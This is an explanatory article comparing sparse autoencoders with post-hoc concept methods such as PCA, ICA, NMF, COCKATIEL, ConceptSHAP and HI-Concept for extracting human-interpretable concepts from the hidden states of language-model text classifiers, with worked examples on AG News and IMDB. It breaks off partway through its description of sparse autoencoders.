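# Extracting concepts from text classifiers: sparse autoencoders compared with post-hoc concept methods

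## What does it mean to extract a concept from a text classifier?

A text classifier reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or Sports or Business for a news item. Developers now mostly build classifiers on language models, which are neural networks that have learned a great deal about language by predicting missing or upcoming words in large collections of text. Such a classifier can be very accurate, but it returns only a label, perhaps with a probability. Concept extraction is the attempt to find which ideas led to the label, by searching the numbers the network computes between reading the text and producing its output.

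*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why someone would want to extract concepts from a classifier. Le Bail and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to sort news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. One test item, headlined "Lithuanians deliver NBA stars another Olympic basketball dunking", reported a 94–90 win over the United States. The classifier labelled it World instead of Sports. The extracted concepts point to a cause other than the two country names, which would be a natural first guess. The label alone gives no way to check that guess.

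### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each vector using information from the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

BERT, the best-known encoder-only model, reads the whole text at once, in both directions. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe, every input begins with an extra token, CLS (for "classification"), which stands for no word. Its hidden state at the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input. In the smaller version of BERT that summary has 768 numbers. To make a classifier with K labels, a developer adds one matrix W of K × 768 weights and computes

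p = softmax(W h),

where h is the final CLS hidden state and softmax turns the K resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For four news topics that means only 3,072 new weights. Training on labelled examples then adjusts these weights together with all 110 million parameters of BERT itself, a step known as fine-tuning. The step matters for what follows, because Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. The hidden state that concept methods take apart is largely a product of the classification task.

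In decoder-only models such as Pythia, GPT-J and Llama, each token draws only on the tokens before it, and the model is trained to predict the next one. Le Bail and colleagues therefore phrase classification as next-token prediction. After the news item, the prompt lists the options with a number for each (0 for World, 1 for Sports and so on), and the model continues with a single digit. The hidden state that summarizes the input is now that of the last token before the answer, because that token can draw on the whole text.

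They fine-tuned the smaller decoders to do this. For two larger ones, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they used soft-prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains only a few artificial token vectors, which are added to the input text to steer the model towards the task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that this works about as well as full fine-tuning once models exceed billions of parameters.

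In all these cases the decision passes through one vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites evidence that other tokens and earlier layers hold useful context that the CLS state discards. This loss matters less for explaining a decision than for making one, because information missing from the final CLS state can no longer affect the label. But a concept found in that state shows only what information reached the end of the network, not how it got there.

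### Cutting the classifier in two

To get at the hidden state, researchers cut the classifier f at some layer ℓ:

f = f≥ℓ ∘ f<ℓ.

The lower part, f<ℓ, turns the text into the hidden state hℓ, and the upper part, f≥ℓ, turns hℓ into the label. (The sign ∘ means "apply the right-hand function first".) Le Bail and colleagues cut their decoders after the second-to-last block of layers and their encoders just before the label head. For Pythia-1B, hℓ has 2,048 numbers.

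The notation leaves out the hidden states of the other tokens, which any layers above the cut also take as input. The cut is useful because a researcher can replace hℓ with a different vector, run only the upper part, and see whether the label changes. Most tests of concepts rely on this replacement.

### Concepts as directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts and that need not have a natural human description. Researchers who study classifiers use the word more narrowly, for a direction in hidden-state space meant to match an idea a person can name. For example, if v is the direction for "basketball", moving a hidden state along v should make the layers above process the input more as they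 would a basketball story.

This presupposes that networks store ideas as directions at all. The assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and in its strong form it holds that a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … ,

where each weight α gives the strength of one idea in the current input. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In its favour, simple linear classifiers can read many properties off hidden states, and adding a single direction to a hidden state can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. Against it, researchers have found information that networks encode in curved or otherwise nonlinear forms. A method that searches only for directions will presumably miss or distort ideas of that kind.

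A concept model translates between hidden states and concepts. In the general form given by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) in *ConSim*, an encoder t maps the hidden state h to a short list of numbers z = t(h), the concept activations, each measuring how strongly one concept is present. A decoder maps z back to a hidden state ĥ, the reconstruction, which is usually only an approximation of h. In the simplest case the decoder is linear, so ĥ is a fixed vector plus the sum of the concept directions, each multiplied by its activation. The upper part of the classifier then takes ĥ as input and produces a label, which completes a route from text to label through concepts. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for such explanations, explain the purpose of this route by saying that someone who can predict the activations from the text, and the output from the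 activations, can simulate the classifier and in that sense understands it.

For the basketball report, concept extraction replaces 2,048 numbers with 20. Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each classifier with ClassifSAE, their variant of the sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds hidden states from a few active units). Three of the concepts were active on the report. Two respond most strongly, on average, to Sports items, and the third to World items. The researchers used integrated gradients, which divides credit for an activation among the input words, to find what had activated each concept. The World concept was strongly activated by the pattern "(AFP) AFP", the mark of the news agency Agence France-Presse, which probably appears often in world news. In their interpretation, this concept outweighed the two Sports concepts and produced the wrong label.

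This diagnosis is specific and fairly plausible, and nobody could have reached it from the label alone, but it is not proven. Le Bail and colleagues themselves call gradient-based attributions noisy, and this is a single example that the method's developers chose. If the diagnosis is correct, deleting the agency's mark or setting the World concept to zero should change the label to Sports, which is easy to check.

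### Why single neurons will not do

The 2,048 numbers are hard to interpret individually, though doing so would be simpler than using a concept model. Each coordinate is called a neuron, and early interpretability research tried to attach a meaning to each one. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. If such a neuron were highly active on the basketball report, a reader would learn almost nothing from that.

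The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these extra directions interfere, because activating one slightly activates others. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because most features are then rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data, for instance with five features and only two dimensions. They showed that networks can store more features than dimensions when the features are sparse, and that polysemantic neurons result.

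It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for these models, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. The argument against reading single neurons holds either way, at least for the hidden states discussed here. Each layer adds to these vectors and passes them on, and no operation on them at that stage singles out individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, and the computation would be essentially unchanged, so there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with the coordinate axes.

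### Who chooses the concepts, and what to call the methods

If concepts are directions, a person or an algorithm has to find the right ones. In supervised methods, a person names the concept in advance. The standard example is TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their hidden states from those of random pictures. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction. TCAV then measures, for example, the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction raises the score for "zebra".

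This works well for testing a suspicion one already has, but it doesn't help find a cause that nobody suspects. Few people would have thought to collect examples of "(AFP) AFP" before looking into a basketball story. Poché and colleagues add in the ConSim paper that labelled concept data is hard to obtain and carries the biases of whoever assembled it. Unsupervised methods therefore look for recurring directions in the hidden states of many texts and leave naming them until afterwards, though some may have no good name.

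The comparison between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and "post-hoc concept methods" covers only unsupervised methods. The terminology is awkward because SAEs are also post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a model that is already trained instead of building concepts into it from the start. Le Bail and colleagues call the SAE a post-hoc technique, and the INTERPRETO library of Poché and colleagues offers SAEs and matrix factorisation as two ways to carry out the same step. Both kinds of method split the model, learn a concept model from its hidden states, attach a meaning to each concept and estimate how much each one matters. They differ in how they learn the concept model. By convention, "post-hoc" refers to the older family, which includes matrix factorisation, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, because SAEs developed in a separate line of research that mostly studied text generation.

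### What a good set of concepts has to do

Le Bail and colleagues judge a set of concepts by three properties. Completeness means that the concepts retain enough of the hidden state for the upper part of the classifier to predict the same label from a reconstruction based on them. Researchers measure this as recovery accuracy. Causality means that removing a concept (ablation) changes the classifier's output. Interpretability means that each concept is active on texts that share an idea a person can recognise.

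None of these requirements is enough. A set of just four concepts for the news classifier, one for each label, could be complete and causal, and each concept would be easy to name. But the explanation of the basketball report would be "World, because World". There is therefore another, unstated requirement that concepts be finer than the labels they explain.

### The four datasets

Much of the evidence comes from four collections of English texts. The sizes and accuracies below are from Le Bail and colleagues, with the sizes rounded.

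| Dataset | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average length in words | Accuracy of Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | 120,000 | 7,600 | 38 | 94.1% |
| IMDB | positive, negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 234 | 95.6% |
| TweetEval Offensive | offensive, non-offensive | 12,000 | 2,000 | 23 | 81.1% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | 45,600 | 14,300 | 19 | 71.7% |

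Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built AG News from a corpus of 496,835 web articles from more than 2,000 sources. They took equal numbers of articles from the four largest categories and kept only each article's title and short description. The repetition in "(AFP) AFP" seems to occur because the title of the basketball report ends with the agency's name in brackets and the description opens with the name again. If so, the classifier picked up a quirk of how the dataset was put together.

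IMDB consists of film reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones, and its texts are by far the longest of the four datasets. The other two tasks come from *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a set of seven tweet-classification tasks assembled from earlier research competitions. The offensive-language data comes from *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), a contest that used more than 14,000 tweets.

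The tweets are harder to classify, with uneven numbers per label and blurrier boundaries between labels. Barbieri and colleagues print one sample about whether everyone is ready to watch "Indakurate Passcott play football". It is labelled non-offensive, which not every reader would accept. Pythia-1B misclassifies more than a quarter of the tweets in the sentiment task. The concepts extracted from it have to account for these errors too, because they are supposed to explain the classifier's decisions, right or wrong.

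## How do post-hoc concept methods find concepts?

Post-hoc concept methods start with the classifier's hidden states. A researcher runs many texts through the lower part of the classifier and stacks the resulting vectors into a matrix H, with one row per text. For AG News and Pythia-1B, H has 120,000 rows and 2,048 columns. The simplest methods search for patterns in this matrix without using the label the classifier then predicts. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept also run the upper part of the classifier and adjust the concepts according to its output.

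### Factorising the hidden states

Matrix factorisation approximates H as the product of two much smaller matrices:

H ≈ Z V.

Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of Z holds the concept activations of one text. With 20 concepts, Z and V together contain about 2.4 million numbers, compared with 246 million in H. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several established techniques all choose Z and V to make the squared error ‖H − ZV‖² small, under different constraints on the two matrices.

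The constraints matter because the error alone does not determine the concepts. For any invertible matrix R of the right size, ZR and R⁻¹V have the same product as Z and V, and so the same error, but generally different directions. Choosing a factorisation method therefore means making an assumption about what concepts are like.

The strictest assumption is that of k-means clustering, in which every text belongs to exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster. This is too strict for most explanations. The basketball report, for example, activated a mixture of three concepts, which k-means cannot express. Four other methods allow mixtures:

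| Method | Constraint | Activations of a new hidden state h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | directions at right angles, in order of variance | z = (h − μ)Vᵀ | ĥ = zV + μ |
| SVD | as for PCA, but without subtracting the mean | z = hVᵀ | ĥ = zV |
| ICA | activations statistically independent | z = (h − μ)W | ĥ = zW⁺ + μ |
| NMF | no negative numbers | the z ≥ 0 that minimises ‖h − zV‖² | ĥ = zV |

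Here μ is the average hidden state, W is a matrix that ICA learns, and W⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The formulas follow ConSim (Poché et al.), which uses all four methods.

**PCA and SVD.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does much the same without first subtracting the mean. No other set of k directions reconstructs the hidden states with a smaller squared error.

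But the directions of greatest variance may not correspond to ideas. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA can miss a concept present in every example, because such a concept adds no variance. PCA also requires its directions to be at right angles to each other. In film reviews, praise for the acting and praise for the script probably often occur together, and if the classifier stores them in similar directions, PCA cannot return both. PCA activations can also be negative, so each concept has a positive and a negative end, which may have little in common. When Poché and colleagues described concepts by the words that activate them, they listed the five highest-scoring words and, for concepts with negative activations, the five lowest-scoring words too.

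One practical advantage of directions at right angles is that deleting one leaves the others unchanged. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness in language processing, applied SVD to classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, in order to delete directions that carry a lot of information about gender and little about occupation. Jourdan warns that SVD is not guaranteed to separate the two this cleanly, and that in a bad case every direction could carry information about both.

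**Independent component analysis (ICA)** assumes that a hidden state is a mixture of sources that vary independently. It is classically used to separate the voices of people speaking at the same time, recorded by several microphones. The algorithm centres the data, rescales them to have the same variance in every direction, and then searches for directions along which the values look least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent sources usually looks more like a bell curve than the sources themselves do.

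The resulting directions need not be at right angles in the original space, which suits related concepts better. Independence is still a strong assumption, and it is false for some concepts one would expect in a news classifier. Each AG News article has only one label, so strong evidence for Sports makes strong evidence for Business less likely.

ICA activations are practically never zero. Each one is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of positive and negative numbers, which almost never cancel exactly, and ICA has no later step that sets small values to zero. Le Bail and colleagues report an activation rate of 100% for ICA on all seven of their classifiers. The same reasoning applies to PCA and SVD. Researchers can find the texts where such a concept has the highest activation, but they need to add a threshold to decide which texts contain it.

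**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative numbers in Z or V, so a hidden state is a sum of parts and no concept can cancel out another. The constraint also produces exact zeros. For example, suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the concept directions are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1). The hidden state (1, 3) equals −2v₁ + 3v₂, but NMF does not permit the −2. The closest permitted approximation is 0v₁ + 2v₂ = (2, 2), which is less accurate but describes the text with one concept instead of two.

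Fel and colleagues measured this trade-off on three image classifiers. Between 44% and 68% of NMF activations were zero, compared with none for PCA, while NMF's reconstruction error was only slightly higher (0.57 against 0.54 for one of the networks). NMF's concepts also changed much less than PCA's when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the data. The figures may differ for text, but NMF produces zeros there for the same reason.

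The drawback of NMF is that H can't contain negative numbers either, because adding and multiplying non-negative numbers never gives a negative one. Hidden states in models such as BERT and Llama contain many negative numbers. The usual remedy is to insert a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, just before the hidden states are read, and to fine-tune the classifier again. Poché and colleagues did this for two smaller models but not for Llama-3-8B, which they had adapted to the task by prompting alone, so they could not use NMF on it. With the ReLU added, NMF explains the altered classifier, which is acceptable for a developer who can deploy that version but not for an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use.

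### COCKATIEL: factorising one class at a time

A factorisation gives directions and activations, but does not show which concepts matter or what they mean. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) builds a full procedure around NMF, adapting an earlier method for images. Its main example is RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned on the IMDB reviews.

The procedure first collects the texts that the classifier labels as, say, positive, whether or not the label is correct. It then cuts them into excerpts, such as sentences of at least six words. Jourdan and colleagues argue that one or two words are too unfocused to explain anything, and that an excerpt should be short enough to contain only one idea. Each excerpt goes through the classifier on its own and supplies one row of H. A classifier trained on reviews of over 200 words may, however, treat an isolated sentence differently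 from the same sentence in context. Working within one class probably helps to avoid explanations like "positive, because positive", since the label doesn't distinguish one excerpt from another, but an idea that matters for both labels has to be discovered twice.

NMF then splits H into activations and directions, usually for 10 or 20 concepts. Many activations are small but not zero, so the researchers count a concept as present only in the excerpts with the highest 10% of its activations.

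To rank the concepts, COCKATIEL multiplies the activations by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the hidden states and runs the rest of the classifier. If turning a concept up and down makes the score for the class fluctuate a lot, the concept is important. The measure is the total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all multipliers except mᵢ) ] / Var(Y),

where Y is the class score and mᵢ is the multiplier of concept i. In words, one holds the other multipliers fixed, measures how much Y varies as mᵢ changes, averages this over many settings of the others, and divides by the total variance of Y.

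The index includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. If Y = 2m₁ + m₂, the variances of the two terms are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If Y = m₁m₂, neither concept has any effect without the other, and each index is 4/7. These add up to more than 1 because each index counts the joint effect in full.

Finally, COCKATIEL links the concepts to words by occlusion. It blanks out one word or clause of an excerpt, recomputes the hidden state, and solves for the concept's activation with the direction held fixed. The drop in activation is the contribution of that word or clause to the concept. Jourdan and colleagues then read the highlighted words and named the concepts by hand. Their names for important concepts include "technically good/interesting movie" on the positive side and "boring/stupid movie" on the negative side. They acknowledge that another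 reader might choose different names.

They also checked the concepts against human annotations. They trained a classifier to predict whether a beer review's overall rating was above 3 out of 5, then looked for concepts that matched passages annotators had marked as about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the best match for appearance had an F1 score of 69 out of 100, and the best match for palate only 32. (F1 combines the share of highlighted text that is correct with the share of correct text that is highlighted.) These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same annotations were used to pick the best concept for each aspect. Still, the classifier was never trained on labels for appearance or taste, so NMF recovered some structure finer than the rating label.

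COCKATIEL uses the classifier's output to select the excerpts and rank the finished concepts, but not to compute the factorisation. If the 20 directions miss something the classifier relies on, the ranking can't add it.

### ConceptSHAP: concepts that recover the label

Factorisation can miss the information a classifier uses. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first has a variance of 100 and no effect on the label. The second has a variance of 1, and the classifier outputs "positive" whenever it is above zero. If PCA may keep only one direction, it keeps the first coordinate, which preserves 99% of the variance but discards the only coordinate that affects the label.

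In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proved that PCA's directions are the best ones for recovering the classifier's output under certain conditions, one of which is that the upper part of the classifier preserves all distances between hidden states. They call these conditions extremely stringent, and real networks can respond very differently to two nearly identical hidden states. They therefore proposed choosing concepts by what the upper part outputs when given the reconstruction. They used the name ConceptSHAP only for an importance score, but later papers, including that of Le Bail and colleagues, use it for the whole method.

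The method represents each concept as a vector cⱼ of length 1 and also scales the hidden state h to length 1. The activation of the concept is their inner product, which is close to 1 if the two point in nearly the same direction, with a threshold β:

zⱼ = ⟨h, cⱼ⟩ if this is at least β, and 0 otherwise.

Yeh and colleagues reason that a small inner product means only that the text is not close to the concept, and that differences between small values are meaningless. They therefore set inner products below a threshold β to 0, with β = 0.3 for text. If a hidden state has inner products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with three concepts, the activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Unlike ICA, the method therefore distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that do not.

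A small neural network g with two layers (and 500 hidden units in their experiments) turns the activations back into a hidden state, ĥ = g(z). This is more flexible than the fixed sum of directions in a factorisation, but it is harder to interpret, because what one concept adds to the reconstruction can depend on which others are active. The upper part of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then computes label probabilities from ĥ. Training adjusts the concept vectors and g to maximise

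log P(y | ĥ) + R(c),

averaged over the training texts, where P(y | ĥ) is the probability that the upper part gives to label y. The researchers could have trained a new network to predict the label directly from the activations. They kept the original upper part because the concepts are meant to explain that particular classifier, and because training g alone is cheaper.

In their formulation, y is the dataset label, not the classifier's prediction. The two usually agree, but they differ when the classifier makes an error, which might be the case one most wants to explain. For the basketball report, this objective favours concepts from which the upper part outputs Sports, although the classifier predicted World.

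The term R(c) is there to make the concepts interpretable, since concepts that merely recover the label could be arbitrary directions. It has two parts:

R(c) = λ₁ · (average of ⟨h, cₖ⟩ over the K hidden states nearest to each concept) − λ₂ · (average of ⟨cⱼ, cₖ⟩ over all pairs of different concepts).

The λ₁ part pulls each concept towards a group of real texts, so that someone who reads the nearest ones may see what they share. Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average number of examples per label. For AG News, with four labels of equal size and batches of 128 texts, K would be 16. The λ₂ part pushes concepts apart so that the method does not find the same idea repeatedly. Two concepts that point in opposite directions score even better than two at right angles, so this part does not force concepts to be at right angles.

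The researchers tested the method on artificial images, where they knew the right concepts. Each image contained some of 15 shapes, but only five shapes determined the labels. Participants looked at the image patches nearest to each extracted concept and named the shape they had in common. With the new method they identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA and 3.8 for k-means. This is fairly good evidence that using the classifier's output helps separate relevant patterns from merely frequent ones. However, the study had only 20 participants, and the researchers set each method to extract exactly five concepts, a number nobody would know in advance for a real text classifier.

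### How the Shapley score divides the credit

Once the concepts are fixed, Yeh and colleagues divide the credit for recovering the labels among them. They start from a completeness score η(S), which is 0 if a set S of concepts recovers labels no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as the full hidden state. The importance of concept i is its Shapley value, a quantity from the theory of cooperative games:

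sᵢ = Σ [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ],

where m is the number of concepts and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. One can picture the concepts joining the explanation one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value is the average amount by which completeness rises when concept i joins.

Take three invented concepts for a news classifier: "basketball", "league tables" and "stock prices". Suppose the completeness scores are as follows.

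| Concepts in the set | η |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| basketball | 0.4 |
| league tables | 0.4 |
| stock prices | 0.3 |
| basketball, league tables | 0.5 |
| basketball, stock prices | 0.7 |
| league tables, stock prices | 0.7 |
| all three | 0.8 |

With three concepts, the formula gives weight 1/3 to the case in which a concept joins first, 1/6 to each of the two cases in which it joins one other concept, and 1/3 to the case in which it joins last. The importance of "basketball" is therefore

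⅓(0.4) + ⅙(0.5 − 0.4) + ⅙(0.7 − 0.3) + ⅓(0.8 − 0.7) = 0.25.

"League tables" also gets 0.25, by symmetry, and "stock prices" gets

⅓(0.3) + ⅙(0.7 − 0.4) + ⅙(0.7 − 0.4) + ⅓(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.30.

"Stock prices" has the highest Shapley value, although it is the weakest concept on its own, because the other two largely duplicate each other. The three values add up to 0.8, the completeness of the whole set, whereas total Sobol indices can add up to more than the whole. The Shapley value is the only score that always adds up to the set's completeness, treats interchangeable concepts equally, gives zero to a concept that never changes completeness, and, for a weighted sum of two completeness scores, equals the same weighted sum of their Shapley values. Computing it exactly requires η for every possible set, over a million sets for 20 concepts, so Yeh and colleagues estimate it by regression.

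In their one experiment on text, they extracted four concepts from an IMDB classifier, a convolutional network with 90% accuracy that reads reviews in overlapping stretches of words. One concept responded to direct condemnation ("worst", "awful", "waste") and scored 0.280. Another responded to milder negative wording ("not", "even", "doesn't") and scored 0.306. The two positive concepts scored 0.174 and 0.141. In theory, the four scores should add up to the set's completeness, which was 0.97, but they add up to 0.90, possibly because they were estimated by regression.

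The milder concept had a higher Shapley score even though the harsher one has a stronger effect on individual reviews. When the researchers appended five typical phrases of the harsh concept to every test review, the average score for "positive" fell from 0.516 to 0.103. With phrases of the milder concept, it fell only to 0.364. They attribute the milder concept's higher Shapley score to its help with lukewarm reviews that the harsh one misses. The Shapley score thus measures how much a concept helps to recover labels across the dataset, not how strongly it affects the classifier's output for any one review.

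### HI-Concept: concepts that change the label

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, argue that concepts chosen to recover predictions may be merely correlated with them. They compare this to ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather increases ice-cream sales and also comes with strong ultraviolet light, which causes sunburn. Ice-cream sales therefore predict sunburn quite well, but banning ice cream would not prevent it. Similarly, a text produces many features in the hidden state, some of which the upper part of the classifier uses while others only accompany them. A concept model trained to predict the output can learn either kind.

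They therefore define the impact of a concept on a text as the change in the classifier's output when the concept's activation becomes zero, and they train concepts to have a high impact. HI-Concept keeps the thresholded activations and the network g of ConceptSHAP, but it minimises a loss with four terms:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑ L_enc + λ_c L_cau.

- L_rec is the cross-entropy between the label probabilities from the real hidden state and those from the reconstruction. It is small when the two agree. Here the target is the classifier's own output, errors included, which suits an explanation better than the dataset's label does.
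- L_reg contains ConceptSHAP's two regularisers with the sign reversed, because HI-Concept minimises where ConceptSHAP maximises. The recommended weights are 0.1 for closeness to real texts and 0.5 for distinctness.
- L_enc, the auto-encoding term, is the mean squared difference between h and ĥ. Without it, g could recover the labels by producing one standard vector for each label, however little those vectors resembled real hidden states.
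- L_cau, the causality term, is the negative of the total change in output when concepts are off:

L_cau = − Σⱼ Σₓ | f≥ℓ(g(z with zⱼ = 0)) − f≥ℓ(g(z)) |.

If the upper part gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and 0.6 when a concept is switched off, the difference is 0.3. Training is meant to increase such differences, whether the probability rises or falls. This discourages redundant concepts, because if two concepts carry the same information, switching off either one changes the probability little, so neither adds much to the causality term.

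Recovering predictions conflicts with making them fragile, and Zhao and colleagues found that pursuing both aims from the start usually gave poor accuracy. They train for 100 passes through the data and add the causality term only after 50. From then on they freeze g and adjust only the concept vectors, to preserve the model's ability to reconstruct. They recommend switching off concepts at random, each with a probability of 0.2. In one passage they instead describe switching off the concept most similar to the input, but in the appendix they advise against this because it can concentrate the impact in a few concepts. They exempt the last concept from being switched off because it stores context that the reconstruction needs, and after training they discard concepts with almost no impact.

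As a side effect, the causality term favours broad concepts. Its sum runs over all texts, so a concept that is active on 5% of them can contribute on only that 5%, however decisive it is there. Consistent with this, HI-Concept's concepts in the experiments of Le Bail and colleagues were active on 39% to 62% of inputs, depending on the classifier, compared with 23% to 38% for ConceptSHAP. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that impact on AG News was highest with five concepts, close to the number of labels, and that concepts from the last layer mostly corresponded to one label each. A strong enough preference for broad concepts leads back to explanations that only repeat the label, such as explaining the prediction "World" by the concept "World".

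The loss also does not fully match the argument for it, because a concept's activation reaches the classifier only through g. If g has learned to translate an "ice cream" activation into a hidden state with strong "ultraviolet light", switching off "ice cream" would change the sunburn prediction. The concept would then count as high-impact even though the original classifier never used it. The causality term makes sure that the reconstruction depends on a concept, but this does not show that the original classifier depends on it.

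An experiment with artificial images does not close this gap. Zhao and colleagues reused the 15 shapes from the earlier study and made irrelevant shapes tend to appear with relevant ones. HI-Concept's average impact exceeded ConceptSHAP's by 0.032 without such correlations and by 0.054 with the strongest ones. But HI-Concept is trained to increase impact, so its higher value is unsurprising. Counting how often each method picked an irrelevant shape would be a more direct test.

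### Why training needs the classifier's upper layers

PCA, ICA and NMF need only the stored matrix H, so researchers don't need the classifier again until they test the concepts. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept need the upper part of the classifier throughout training, because their losses depend on label probabilities, which only the upper part can compute from a reconstruction.

At every training step, the upper part processes the current reconstructions. Backpropagation from the loss through the same layers then computes how small changes in g or in a concept vector would affect the output. The weights of these layers stay fixed, but they must be in memory for both passes. For a decoder-only model, the hidden states of the other tokens must be available too. HI-Concept also runs the upper part with some concepts switched off, to compare the outputs with and without them.

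The methods differ greatly in running time. For BERT on AG News, Zhao and colleagues report 2.5 seconds for PCA, 29 minutes for ConceptSHAP and 37 minutes for HI-Concept. On a faster processor, Le Bail and colleagues needed 9 minutes for ConceptSHAP and 11 for HI-Concept with BERT, which they cut just before the label head. The times rose to 46 and 84 minutes with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where a full block of layers lies above the cut. These times are still practical for a single explanation, but Le Bail and colleagues cut every classifier near its end. Looking for concepts in earlier layers would put more of the network above the cut and make each training step slower.

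## How does a sparse autoencoder find concepts, and how is it adapted to classification?

Factorisation methods such as PCA and ICA describe every text with the same short list of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions and uses only a handful for each hidden state. This design draws on the idea of superposition and assumes that a network stores far more concepts than the few active in any one text.

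### The equations

An SAE is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns a hidden state h of d numbers into m activations, and its decoder turns the activations back into a hidden state:

z = σ(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned vector that acts as an average hidden state, and σ is a function that sets most activations to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one SAE feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is b plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Le Bail and colleagues do not subtract b in the encoder, but their encoder can compute the same functions because b_enc can supply the same constant shift.

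This is still a factorisation of the form H ≈ ZV, but V usually has more rows (directions) than columns (dimensions). For Pythia-1B, Le Bail and colleagues use 4,096 features for 2,048-dimensional hidden states. The encoder computes a new text's activations in one pass, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for each text.

Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The SAE also needs a limit on the number of active features. Without one, an SAE with 4,096 features could copy every hidden state exactly by assigning two features to each of the 2,048 coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative values. Each feature would then represent a single neuron, with all its unrelated meanings. The limit rules out this copy because it needs about 2,048 active features per text.

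### Two ways to enforce sparsity

The older way is to add a penalty on the size of the activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied a penalty of this kind to small language models such as Pythia-70M. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) used it on BERT, with 1,024 features and λ = 0.001, to compare three layers before and after fine-tuning.

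To see what the penalty does, suppose there is only one feature, its direction has length 1, and the hidden state contains an amount a of it. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an amount of 0.4 becomes 0, which removes a weak and probably irrelevant activation. But an amount of 3 becomes 2.5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this systematic underestimation shrinkage. In a classifier, the upper layers therefore receive a weakened version of every concept, which could change the label of a borderline text.

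The alternative is to keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b)).

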